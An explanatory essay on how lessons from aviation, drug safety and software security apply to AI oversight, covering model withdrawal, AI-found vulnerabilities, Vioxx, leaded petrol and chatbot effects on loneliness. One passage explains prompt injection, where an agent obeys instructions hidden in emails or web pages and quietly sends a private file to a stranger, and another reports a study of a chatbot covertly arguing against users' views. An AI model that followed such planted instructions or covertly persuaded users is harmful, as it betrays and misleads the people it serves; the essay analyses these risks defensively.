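A provider can switch off a model on its own computers much faster than airlines can ground a fleet. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. Knowing what depends on the model is harder. A provider knows its own customers, but often not the patients, passengers or benefit claimants those customers serve. A clinic may not know that its appointment software relies on a particular model until the software stops working. Regulators would need a register of high-stakes uses as well as a list of accounts. For open-weight models, nobody has a complete list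 of copies.

A regulator would also need the power to act. California could bar Waymo from its freeways because the company needs a state permit to operate there. Most chatbot providers need no comparable permit to answer medical questions. An order would have to name a specific version of the chatbot, and outsiders would need to be able to confirm which version was running. Providers' unannounced updates make that difficult.

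Stopping a model would hurt people as well. Most people could probably wait for ChatGPT's recipes and draft emails, but someone who relies on it during a mental health crisis may not be able to, and a business whose agents are halfway through moving its records could lose data. Providers could plan for this by having agents save their work and stop in stages, much as Waymo sent its cars back to the depots in waves. The exception that let airlines fly empty A320s to a workshop is another useful precedent, because it allowed only the flights needed for repair.

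Most faults wouldn't require a complete shutdown:

| Measure | What users lose | When it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous model | Improvements since that model | The fault arrived with the new model |
| Turn off one function, such as payments | Tasks that need it | The fault is confined to that function |
| Stop high-stakes uses | AI help in places such as hospitals | Errors are dangerous mainly there |
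| Switch the model off | Everything that relies on it | The fault is severe and narrower measures fail |

Returning to the previous model is the closest equivalent to the A320 repair. It works only if the provider has kept that model ready, with enough computing power to serve everyone, and if the older model doesn't have the same fault. Rival companies couldn't easily take over. A rival with a third of ChatGPT's traffic and 20% spare capacity could absorb only about 7% of ChatGPT's messages. If everyone tried to switch at once, the rival's service could fail too.

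A provider could find many of these problems in advance by moving 1% of its customers to the backup for an hour, with notice, and seeing what breaks. The test would cost money and annoy people. But regulators who knew that a rollback worked could order one on fairly weak evidence, as EASA did, instead of waiting for a second disaster.

They would also have to decide when the model could return. The FAA listed seven faults or weaknesses in the MAX and its maintenance, checked a remedy for each, and had Boeing's changes reviewed by experts who had not worked on the original approval. For an AI model, a regulator might require proof that a dangerous answer now occurs less than once in a million relevant questions. By the 3/*p* rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million realistic test questions without a failure. A computer can generate that many quickly, but someone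 would have to establish that they resembled what users actually ask, and with the model withdrawn, there would be no current users to learn from.

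## Software flaws found by AI, and attackers who learn too

Even after a tester has put three million realistic questions to a chatbot, an attacker will look for one that the tester left out. Software companies have faced attackers for decades. In 2026 AI made finding exploitable flaws much faster, but organisations still take months to fix many of them and install the fixes.

### Hazard rates with an intelligent opponent

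Aviation's falling accident rate depends on hazards that don't adapt, so a lesson from 1980 about ice on a wing is still useful. People change their methods when they meet a new defense, as when a burglar finds a new lock on the door and tries the window. When the danger comes from people, the hazard rate depends on what they know and want as well as on how well the product is built. It can stay near zero for years and then jump within a day because one attacker finds a flaw.

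A long period without attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a program has run for ten years without an attack. By the 3/*p* rule, attackers could still be finding a usable flaw up to 0.3 times a year, which would mean a 26% chance of an attack in the next year. If new tools let them search ten times as fast, that chance could be as high as 95%. An aircraft's record of ten winters without an accident would lose value in this way only if the weather changed.

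Attackers also return to old flaws. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026) examined 1,732 flaws from a US government list of known exploited flaws. For 45% of them, more than a year passed between publication and confirmed exploitation. Some of these gaps are longer because the list began in 2021 and took in many older flaws, but a flaw that nobody has exploited after six months is still not safe to ignore.

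Fixing a flaw can help attackers, because the fix may reveal where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study published fixes than to search for unknown flaws, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a security company. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week. Attackers moved even faster on the React flaw behind Cloudflare's urgent update.

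A server-side update avoids most of this problem. If a chatbot provider fixes its own servers before announcing anything, attackers who learn about the flaw from the announcement have no vulnerable copy left to attack. Programs on customers' machines and open-weight models remain exposed until the people running them install the fix.

### The surge in recorded flaws

Researchers and companies record software flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck, which sells data on such flaws, had counted 100,222 entries for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. At mid-year, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) had cited a forecast of only about 66,000 for the year.

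Microsoft's repairs have grown even faster. In October it fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its monthly release, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total to over 5,100. A year earlier, it averaged about 100 a month (Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase.

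Most of these flaws were probably in the code before anyone recorded them, so the surge mainly reflects better detection. The catalogue grew partly because organisations changed how they report flaws. But AI models have also become good at finding them. On one academic test, they found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

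### Where the learning loop jams

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then closed to the general public, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself. Anyone can read the code of these programs, and their maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to the findings:

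| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic's public ledger of 7,349 findings has a lower figure for repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger, with 217 findings marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The rest were duplicates, withdrawn or not yet reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if the ledger doesn't mark it "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of repair, but it is still only an eighth of the flaws reported.

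The backlog has grown quickly. By 22 May Anthropic had counted 1,596 reported flaws, according to a figure quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the number fixed at 97. By November, maintainers had received about 3,500 more reports and patched about 530 more flaws, or nearly seven new reports for each patch. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent them nothing else. The situation may be better than these figures suggest, since many of the reports are recent and some describe flaws that don't exist.

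Those mistaken reports use up the time that maintainers need for repairs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Anthropic's published accuracy rate is 94.2%, but it covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. This removed a bottleneck at Anthropic by shifting the checking to maintainers who were already overloaded.

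Critics also wanted more evidence that the findings mattered. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic now posts a digital fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody has altered the details. They still can't judge how serious a flaw is until Anthropic publishes the details.

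After maintainers release a fix, organisations still have to install it. A Moody's report found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data date from February 2026, before most of the surge. If organisations install a fix at a steady rate with a median of 87 days, about 97% of vulnerable systems will still lack it after four days. The first group was already attacking BeyondTrust's customers by then.

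Some of the delay is sensible. Companies often test updates before installing them, and CrowdStrike's faulty file is a good reason to. Microsoft bundles many fixes together, so 1,400 fixes don't require 1,400 installations, but a larger bundle has more ways to break something else. Organisations now have to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of an attack far more often than in 2025.

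*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of unrepaired serious flaws were more than 90 days old. This shows that firms leave some serious flaws open for a long time, but not how quickly they repair a typical one. A firm that repairs nine flaws in ten within a day and never repairs the tenth would also have a backlog made up almost entirely of old flaws.

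In the formula for harm before correction, AI has greatly reduced the days to detect a flaw but has had much less effect on the days to fix it and the days for the fix to spread. When a defender finds a flaw early, that prevents no attacks until somebody installs the fix. In the meantime, each additional person who knows about the flaw makes a leak more likely.

### Why attacks have grown more slowly

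Most software flaws never hurt anyone, because attackers use only a few of them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published, down from 2.7% in late 2023. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, still put the share at about 1.4% in November. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws found by AI, or 1.3%, so these flaws were no more likely to be attacked than others.

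Even if the share of published flaws under attack stayed at 1.4%, doubling the number published would double the number under attack. So far, Garrity's count of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the number published, rising 10% from one half-year to the next while published flaws rose 45%. Google, using a narrower definition, counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Attackers are also getting faster, with the median time from publication to known exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

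The low share helps defenders decide what to repair first. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. By mid-October, the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list that year, while the company had fixed more than 4,000. A security team that patched those 26 immediately and the others later would avoid much of the danger, but it would be relying on someone else being attacked first.

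Even before 2026, attackers may have had more flaws than they had skilled people to exploit, in which case thousands more would make little difference. AI agents could supply that labour, and there are early signs of this. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned to use a previously unknown flaw on a wide scale, with attack code that Google believes AI helped to develop. Google may have stopped the attack. But AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents that the security company Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). The real share could be higher, since victims often can't tell how an attacker prepared.

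Defenders can use AI to fix flaws in software as well as to find them. Anthropic reported in its first update on Glasswing that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Large companies with paid engineers and control over their own code can therefore speed up the whole process. Volunteers who maintain a program in their spare time are less likely to keep up, even if AI drafts the patches, because someone must check that each patch works.

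AI models can also write machine-checked proofs, which offer a more lasting defence than patches because they can rule out every flaw of a particular kind in a piece of code, rather than fixing one flaw at a time. Attackers then can't find a flaw of that kind, however skilled they become. But a proof covers only the property that engineers thought to specify, and most of the world's software has no such proofs.

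This evidence supports Garrity's view that the danger has been real but modest so far. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because defenders had the best models first, and models that anyone can download are only months behind. The value of that head start depends on how many fixes people install before it runs out.

### AI systems as targets

Attackers also target AI products. Garrity counted 28 flaws in AI products that attackers were known to have exploited by the middle of 2026, including two in LangFlow, an open-source tool for building AI agents. Attackers used LangFlow to break into computers, collect passwords and keys, probably for AI services, and install programs that mined cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. These were ordinary software flaws, which a maintainer can patch, but they attracted attackers because companies give AI tools access to so much else.

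Prompt injection is harder to fix. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, and the model follows them as if they had come from its user. A person who asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails may not know that one of them contains instructions meant for the agent.

No lasting fix is known, because a language model receives its user's request and the outside text as one stream of words. Databases had a similar problem when they ran text typed into a form as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no equally firm boundary, so it has to work out from context which instructions to follow. It needs to follow some of those it reads, such as the steps in a manual that the user has asked it to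 carry out.

Training has made models much more resistant to attackers' instructions, as GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's message-board test suggests, but attackers will study the new model and write new ones. By the 3/*p* rule, an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding within 3,000, and each attempt costs almost nothing. The attacker can then reuse the successful attack on other copies of the same model.

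Developers can reduce the damage even if they can't prevent every attack. An agent that reads emails from strangers doesn't need to be able to send payments, and the developer can require a person to approve anything irreversible. These limits make agents less useful, so companies are tempted to relax them. OpenAI's round-the-clock agents, for example, can read a lot of text that their owners never see. Constantly asking for permission is a poor solution too, because people soon start approving requests without reading them.

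Successful prompt injections may also go unreported, because an agent can send a private file to a stranger and still produce the summary its owner asked for. A provider that sees few complaints can't conclude that few attacks have succeeded.

### How aviation handles deliberate attack

Aviation handles attacks and accidents separately. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention covers accident investigation, and Annex 17 covers protection against hijackers and bombers. In the United States, the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI if a crash appears to be a crime. Accident investigators publish detailed findings, while security agencies keep many of theirs secret so that attackers can't use them. Security agencies also send people to try to smuggle weapons past screeners, instead of waiting for a real attack to expose a weakness.

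Security measures are also harder to evaluate than safety measures. Many airports still restrict liquids because of a plot that British police broke up in 2006. The years without such an attack could mean that the rule works, that attackers lost interest or that they switched to other methods. A measure against one attacker can also help another. After September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

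AI companies can't neatly separate accidents from attacks. Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook their November 2025 outage for an attack, and an AI agent that leaks a file may have misunderstood its user or followed an attacker's instructions. An AI incident board would need to accept reports of both, publishing the lessons of accidents and sharing the details of attacks in confidence with other companies that have the same weakness. Too much secrecy would recreate the problem of 1974, when one airline knew that the approach to Dulles airport was dangerous and the others didn't.

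Software already has a compromise between secrecy and publication, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately, allows a set time for a repair, and then publishes the details so that everyone can learn from them. This works only if the maintainer can finish the repair before the deadline. By July 2026, more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed their deadlines without being published, according to Garrity. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but withholding them leaves users unaware that they need to protect themselves.

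## Vioxx, leaded petrol and harms recognised late

Anyone with a copy of a program can confirm a software flaw by running it, but confirming that a product slowly makes people ill takes much longer, because people also fall ill without it. Merck had sold the painkiller Vioxx for more than five years before one trial found that it nearly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. If chatbots make some people lonelier or more dependent, that harm could be just as hard to notice.

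### The VIGOR trial and the argument about naproxen

Long use of older painkillers such as naproxen can cause bleeding ulcers. Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve arthritis pain with less damage to the stomach, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in May 1999. Studies at that time had shown no significant heart risk, according to Connecticut Public (2004), but they were poorly suited to finding one. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* reports that the early trials included few patients with heart or circulatory disease. In Western Australia, 69% of older people on arthritis medicines were also taking medicines for such conditions.

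Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. It enrolled over 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, and those on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems. But in the data behind the article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in November 2000, 17 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Either Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. VIGOR had no placebo group, which could have shown which it was, though it is hard to justify leaving people with painful arthritis untreated for months.

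The article favoured the explanation that naproxen had protected people from heart attacks. To account for the whole difference, it would have had to prevent about three-quarters of them. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined the results of observational studies and put the reduction at only 14%.

There had in fact been 20 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, three more than the article reported. The journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the article's authors had known about those three more than four months before publication. They cited a memo subpoenaed in the lawsuits against Merck. In a reply quoted in CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, Merck said the three cases came after a cut-off date set in advance. Merck also said it had told the regulator about them in 2000 and presented them publicly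 in February 2001, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*.

Including the three cases raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. Seventeen cases against four was already alarming, so the choice of explanation probably delayed recognition more than the missing cases did.

By the end of 2000, the combined trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and those on Vioxx were 2.3 times as likely to have one as the other patients. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* concludes that Vioxx should have left the market several years earlier. A later analysis of 30 trials reached a similar conclusion. Merck disagreed, and MDedge reports that the company called the later analysis's methods flawed and said that all its authors were or had been consultants for people suing Merck.

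The early evidence of Vioxx's heart risk looks clearer in hindsight than it was. A regulator that checks a harmless drug's accumulating results five times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. But a regulator can respond to an alarm by demanding a trial rather than withdrawing the drug. Scientists urged the regulator to demand a trial of Vioxx's heart risk in 2001, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Instead, in April 2002, the regulator told Merck to add precautions to the package insert.

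### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The decisive evidence came from a trial that Merck ran to find a new use for Vioxx. APPROVe tested whether the drug could prevent the return of polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Its patients did not need Vioxx for pain, so half of them could take a placebo for three years. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported these results for heart attacks, strokes and other events that blood clots can cause:

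| | Vioxx | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patient-years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Patients with a confirmed event | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |

Merck stopped the trial and withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. About 2 million people were taking it, and by the company's count more than 84 million had taken it at some time. Sales in 2003 were $2.5 billion. The chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said he thought Merck could have kept selling Vioxx with a new warning but chose not to because patients had alternatives (KFF Health News, *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*). *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, a letter defending the company (Heinley, 2006), called any suggestion that Merck had acted improperly "simply false".

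In APPROVe, the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months, which made the harm look slow to develop. The apparent delay may be partly due to chance, given the small numbers, since the combined earlier trials showed little sign that relative risk depended on a trial's length.

### What one doctor could see

Suppose a doctor has 50 patients like those in APPROVe. If all of them take Vioxx for a year, the doctor should expect 0.75 events, compared with 0.39 if none of them take it. With all 50 on Vioxx, the doctor has a 47% chance of seeing no events and only a 17% chance of seeing two or more. When a 60-year-old patient does have a heart attack, age, smoking and blood pressure are all obvious possible causes. Even someone who knew the trial's results could put the chance that Vioxx was responsible at only about 48%, since (1.50 − 0.78) ÷ 1.50 = 0.48.

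A trial can find what a doctor can't, if it is large enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, it needs roughly

*patient-years in each group = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₀) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²*

where *r₀* is the yearly event rate without the drug and *r₁* the rate with it. With the placebo group's rate of 0.78 per 100 patient-years, this gives:

| Effect of the drug on the rate | Patient-years needed in each group |
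|---|---|
| Up 20% | 55,000 |
| Up 50% | 10,000 |
| Up 92%, as in APPROVe | 3,500 |
| Tripled | 1,000 |

APPROVe was therefore barely large enough to detect the harm. If Vioxx had raised the rate by 20%, a trial of that size would probably have missed it, even though that increase would have hurt thousands of the drug's millions of users. A trial also has to last long enough, because brief use by many people, as with GPT-4o's April update, can't reveal a slow harm.

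Doctors fail to report more than 90% of serious suspected side effects to regulators, according to an estimate cited in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). Reporting works especially badly for illnesses that are common even without the drug. Moslemzadeh and colleagues instead used British general practitioners' records to look for the earliest date at which anyone could have found the harm from Vioxx (rofecoxib).

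The researchers first compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had not. Current use raised the risk by 18%, an effect detectable three years after launch. They then compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months. This removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as their genes, and it gave an increase of 83%, detectable after two years. But the second method can exaggerate the risk of a drug that is becoming more popular, because people are more likely to be taking it later, whether or not it harms them. The two estimates differ enough to call for caution, though either method would have detected the increased risk well before 2004.

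Doctors' written notes may contain warnings that standard diagnosis codes miss. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* reports that a search of notes on arthritis patients linked Vioxx to heart attacks with an odds ratio of 2.06. Diagnosis codes for the same patients gave an odds ratio of 1.52, which was too uncertain to rule out chance.

### How many people Vioxx harmed

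The best-known estimate is that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal. It was calculated by applying the relative risks from the trials, five for high doses and two for standard ones, to about 107 million American prescriptions. The range reflects different assumptions about how often such patients have heart attacks without the drug, but leaves out the uncertainty in the relative risks. In Californian health records, the relative risk was only 1.34 compared with people who had stopped taking painkillers of this type. Using that figure for every dose would reduce the estimate to between 20,000 and 31,000.

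Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible worldwide total of 1.3 million excess cases, which comes from applying APPROVe's excess of 16 cases per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. That is almost certainly too high, because APPROVe's patients took Vioxx for an average of 2.4 years and many ordinary users took it for a few weeks.

More than 80 million people used Vioxx, but the evidence that ended its sale came from a trial of 2,586. Rapid adoption greatly increased the harm without helping researchers learn about it much sooner. Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, proposed a two-year moratorium on advertising new drugs directly to the public, to keep marketing from getting so far ahead of research. With fewer early users, Vioxx would have caused fewer heart attacks, and the trials could have gone ahead at the same pace.

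### Thalidomide and leaded petrol

Doctors traced the harm from thalidomide sooner because the malformations it caused were rare and distinctive. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. Worldwide, about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations, often with hands or feet growing almost directly from the trunk. Most doctors would never have expected to see such a baby, so several in one hospital were a clear warning. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician who had asked mothers what they had taken, warned Grünenthal about the drug. The company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks.

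Four years was still a long time for such a visible harm. Several months of the delay were unavoidable, because nobody could see the damage until the babies were born. Thalidomide also damaged nerves in adults, causing numbness and tingling. Doctors had begun reporting this before Lenz's warning, but those symptoms have many other causes, and the drug stayed on sale.

Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in 1923, after General Motors found that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In 1924 several workers at plants making the additive died after hallucinations and convulsions, and public health experts, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison whole cities. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for further study. Robert Kehoe did much of the research over the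 next four decades, in a laboratory funded by the lead and car industries. He argued that everyone naturally has some lead in their body and that ordinary amounts do no harm.

Kehoe was difficult to prove wrong because almost everyone had breathed the fumes. The geochemist Clair Patterson found a comparison in old polar ice, which contained far less lead than recent snow. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests. Lead lowers scores by a few points, too little for a parent or teacher to notice in one child. American blood lead levels then fell along with the use of leaded petrol, which was better evidence of where the lead had come from.

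Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the fuel first went on sale. Late recognition of the harm explains only part of that delay. Many governments knew about the harm by the 1980s but kept the fuel because replacing it cost money.

Four conditions help to explain why people recognise some harms late:

| | Thalidomide | Vioxx | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
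| Is the harm common without the product? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delay before the harm shows | Months | Months, perhaps longer | Years |
| Unexposed people for comparison | Many | Few in long trials | Almost none |
| Did the seller hold or fund key evidence? | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Years from first sale to final withdrawal | 4 (West Germany) | 5 | 98 |

### Social media

Social media meets all four conditions. Anxiety and loneliness are common in teenagers anyway, and any effect may take years to appear. By the time researchers began to study its effects seriously, nearly every teenager in rich countries was online. The companies hold most of the data.

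Depression among American teenagers began to rise in the early 2010s, as smartphones spread. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks social media is a major cause, especially for girls. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replies that most of the evidence is correlational, that the associations are small or mixed, and that unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online.

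Experiments avoid that last problem, and they have mostly found small effects. In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to give up Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ. However, an experiment on individuals can't measure what would happen if everyone around them quit too. A teenager who quits alone may miss invitations, but if a whole school quit, its pupils might go back to meeting in person.

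Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare colleges that already had it with those still waiting. They found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived. This research would have been impossible if Facebook had opened to every college on the same day, and most AI products are released to everyone at once.

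American juries have ruled against social media companies while researchers still disagree about the harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their products since childhood. In the same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. The companies said they would appeal, and thousands of similar claims were still pending. A verdict that a company acted carelessly towards one user is little evidence of the average effect on a billion others.

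Lawsuits have also revealed evidence that the companies held. Court filings made public in November 2025 allege that Meta dropped an internal study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says the study's method was flawed. Outsiders learned of the study about five years after it ended, roughly as long as the Merck memo took to emerge.

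### AI companions and loneliness

AI companions are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

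The survey can't show whether the companions made anyone lonelier. Suppose, as an invented example, that companions have no effect whatever, but lonely people are more likely to try them:

| Of 1,000 young people | Use a companion | Don't use one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 who are lonely | 100 | 100 |
| 800 who are not | 230 | 570 |
| Share who are lonely | 30% | 15% |

A third of this group uses an AI companion, as in the survey, and users are twice as likely to be lonely as non-users. A survey would produce the same figures if companions caused the loneliness. Asking the same people again a year later would help somewhat, but the best way to find out whether companions cause loneliness is to randomly assign people to use one or not.

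In a 2025 randomised trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants choose how long to talk.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (coefficient −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI (−0.16). The 14-day group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

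84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so most were not using it for company. Some wrote that when they went without ChatGPT, they had asked other people for help with tasks. If that explains the result, a chatbot could make people a little lonelier just by answering questions they would otherwise have taken to a colleague. No test of the chatbot's answers would detect this, because every answer could be excellent.

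The evidence is still thin. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and some may have made an extra effort to see friends or reported what they thought the researchers wanted. The first result would arise by chance about three times in 100 if AI had no effect. Participants also gave up AI for only two weeks, so the trial can't show the effects of using it for five years. But the trial is better evidence of an effect than the Gallup survey, though it had about one twenty-fifth as many participants.

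### Slow persuasion

A chatbot could also gradually change what people believe. AI is already very persuasive in single conversations. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments with 6,923 people. AI changed more minds, and it raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers did. Its advantage came from supplying large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

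In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested whether persuasion builds up over time when users don't know about it. In the experiment, 3,160 people were given a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, some of whom had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

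| | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The result counts against the fear that chatbots are secretly changing their users' politics on a large scale. Most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often, so the hidden version had few chances to argue. It might have more effect over several years, or on subjects that come up daily, such as a user's marriage or health.

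No user would notice a shift of one percentage point, and researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it reliably from one yes-or-no answer per person. But if a chatbot moved a billion users one point in the same direction, 10 million people would change their answer, which could decide a close election.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power found in experiments has not appeared in the real world. That absence is good evidence against large effects, since political campaigns have a strong incentive to use a tool that wins votes. It is weaker evidence against small, slow effects, which would leave few visible traces.

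### What the logs could show

AI companies have evidence that Merck lacked. Merck could not watch patients take their pills, but a chatbot provider normally has a record of what each user wrote, when, and which model replied. The successful search through doctors' notes suggests that such text could be valuable. A provider can also randomly assign users to two versions of its product and compare the results, much as OpenAI did when it tested its sycophantic update on a small group.

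AI providers can have enough users to detect very small effects. Suppose a new version of ChatGPT raised the weekly share of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent from 0.15%, OpenAI's 2025 estimate, to 0.165%. Detecting the difference would take about 1.1 million users in each group, or roughly one in a thousand of OpenAI's users, by the formula used for Vioxx. No drug company could run a trial of that size, but OpenAI could have an answer in about a week. It would need strong safeguards and users who had agreed to take part.

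The answer could still be misleading. If the new version is warmer, more people may tell it about suicidal thoughts they already had, so the count would rise even if nobody felt worse. The count could also fall because people stop confiding in a colder version. Logs also end when a user leaves, and someone who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died, as plaintiffs say some GPT-4o users did.

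A provider would have to ask volunteers for permission to link their chatbot use to their health records to learn what happened to them. If one user in 1,000 is admitted to hospital with psychosis each year, which is a guess, detecting a doubling of that rate would require following about 24,000 people in each group for a year. Although that is large for a medical study, it is a small share of a billion users.

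Outside researchers can't search a provider's logs for early signs of harm, though Zhao and colleagues didn't need OpenAI's help to ask people how lonely they felt. Outsiders mostly see the broad categories that companies choose to publish, conversations that volunteers donate, and documents from lawsuits. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but its drafters weren't thinking of private chatbot conversations.

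Providers could let independent researchers run their analyses on company computers, so that users' conversations stay within the company's systems. They could also publicly register each internal study of users' well-being before it starts, as drug companies now do with most clinical trials. A company could still stop a study that was going badly, but outsiders would know the study had existed and could ask for the results.

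## The EU AI Act and the Collingridge dilemma

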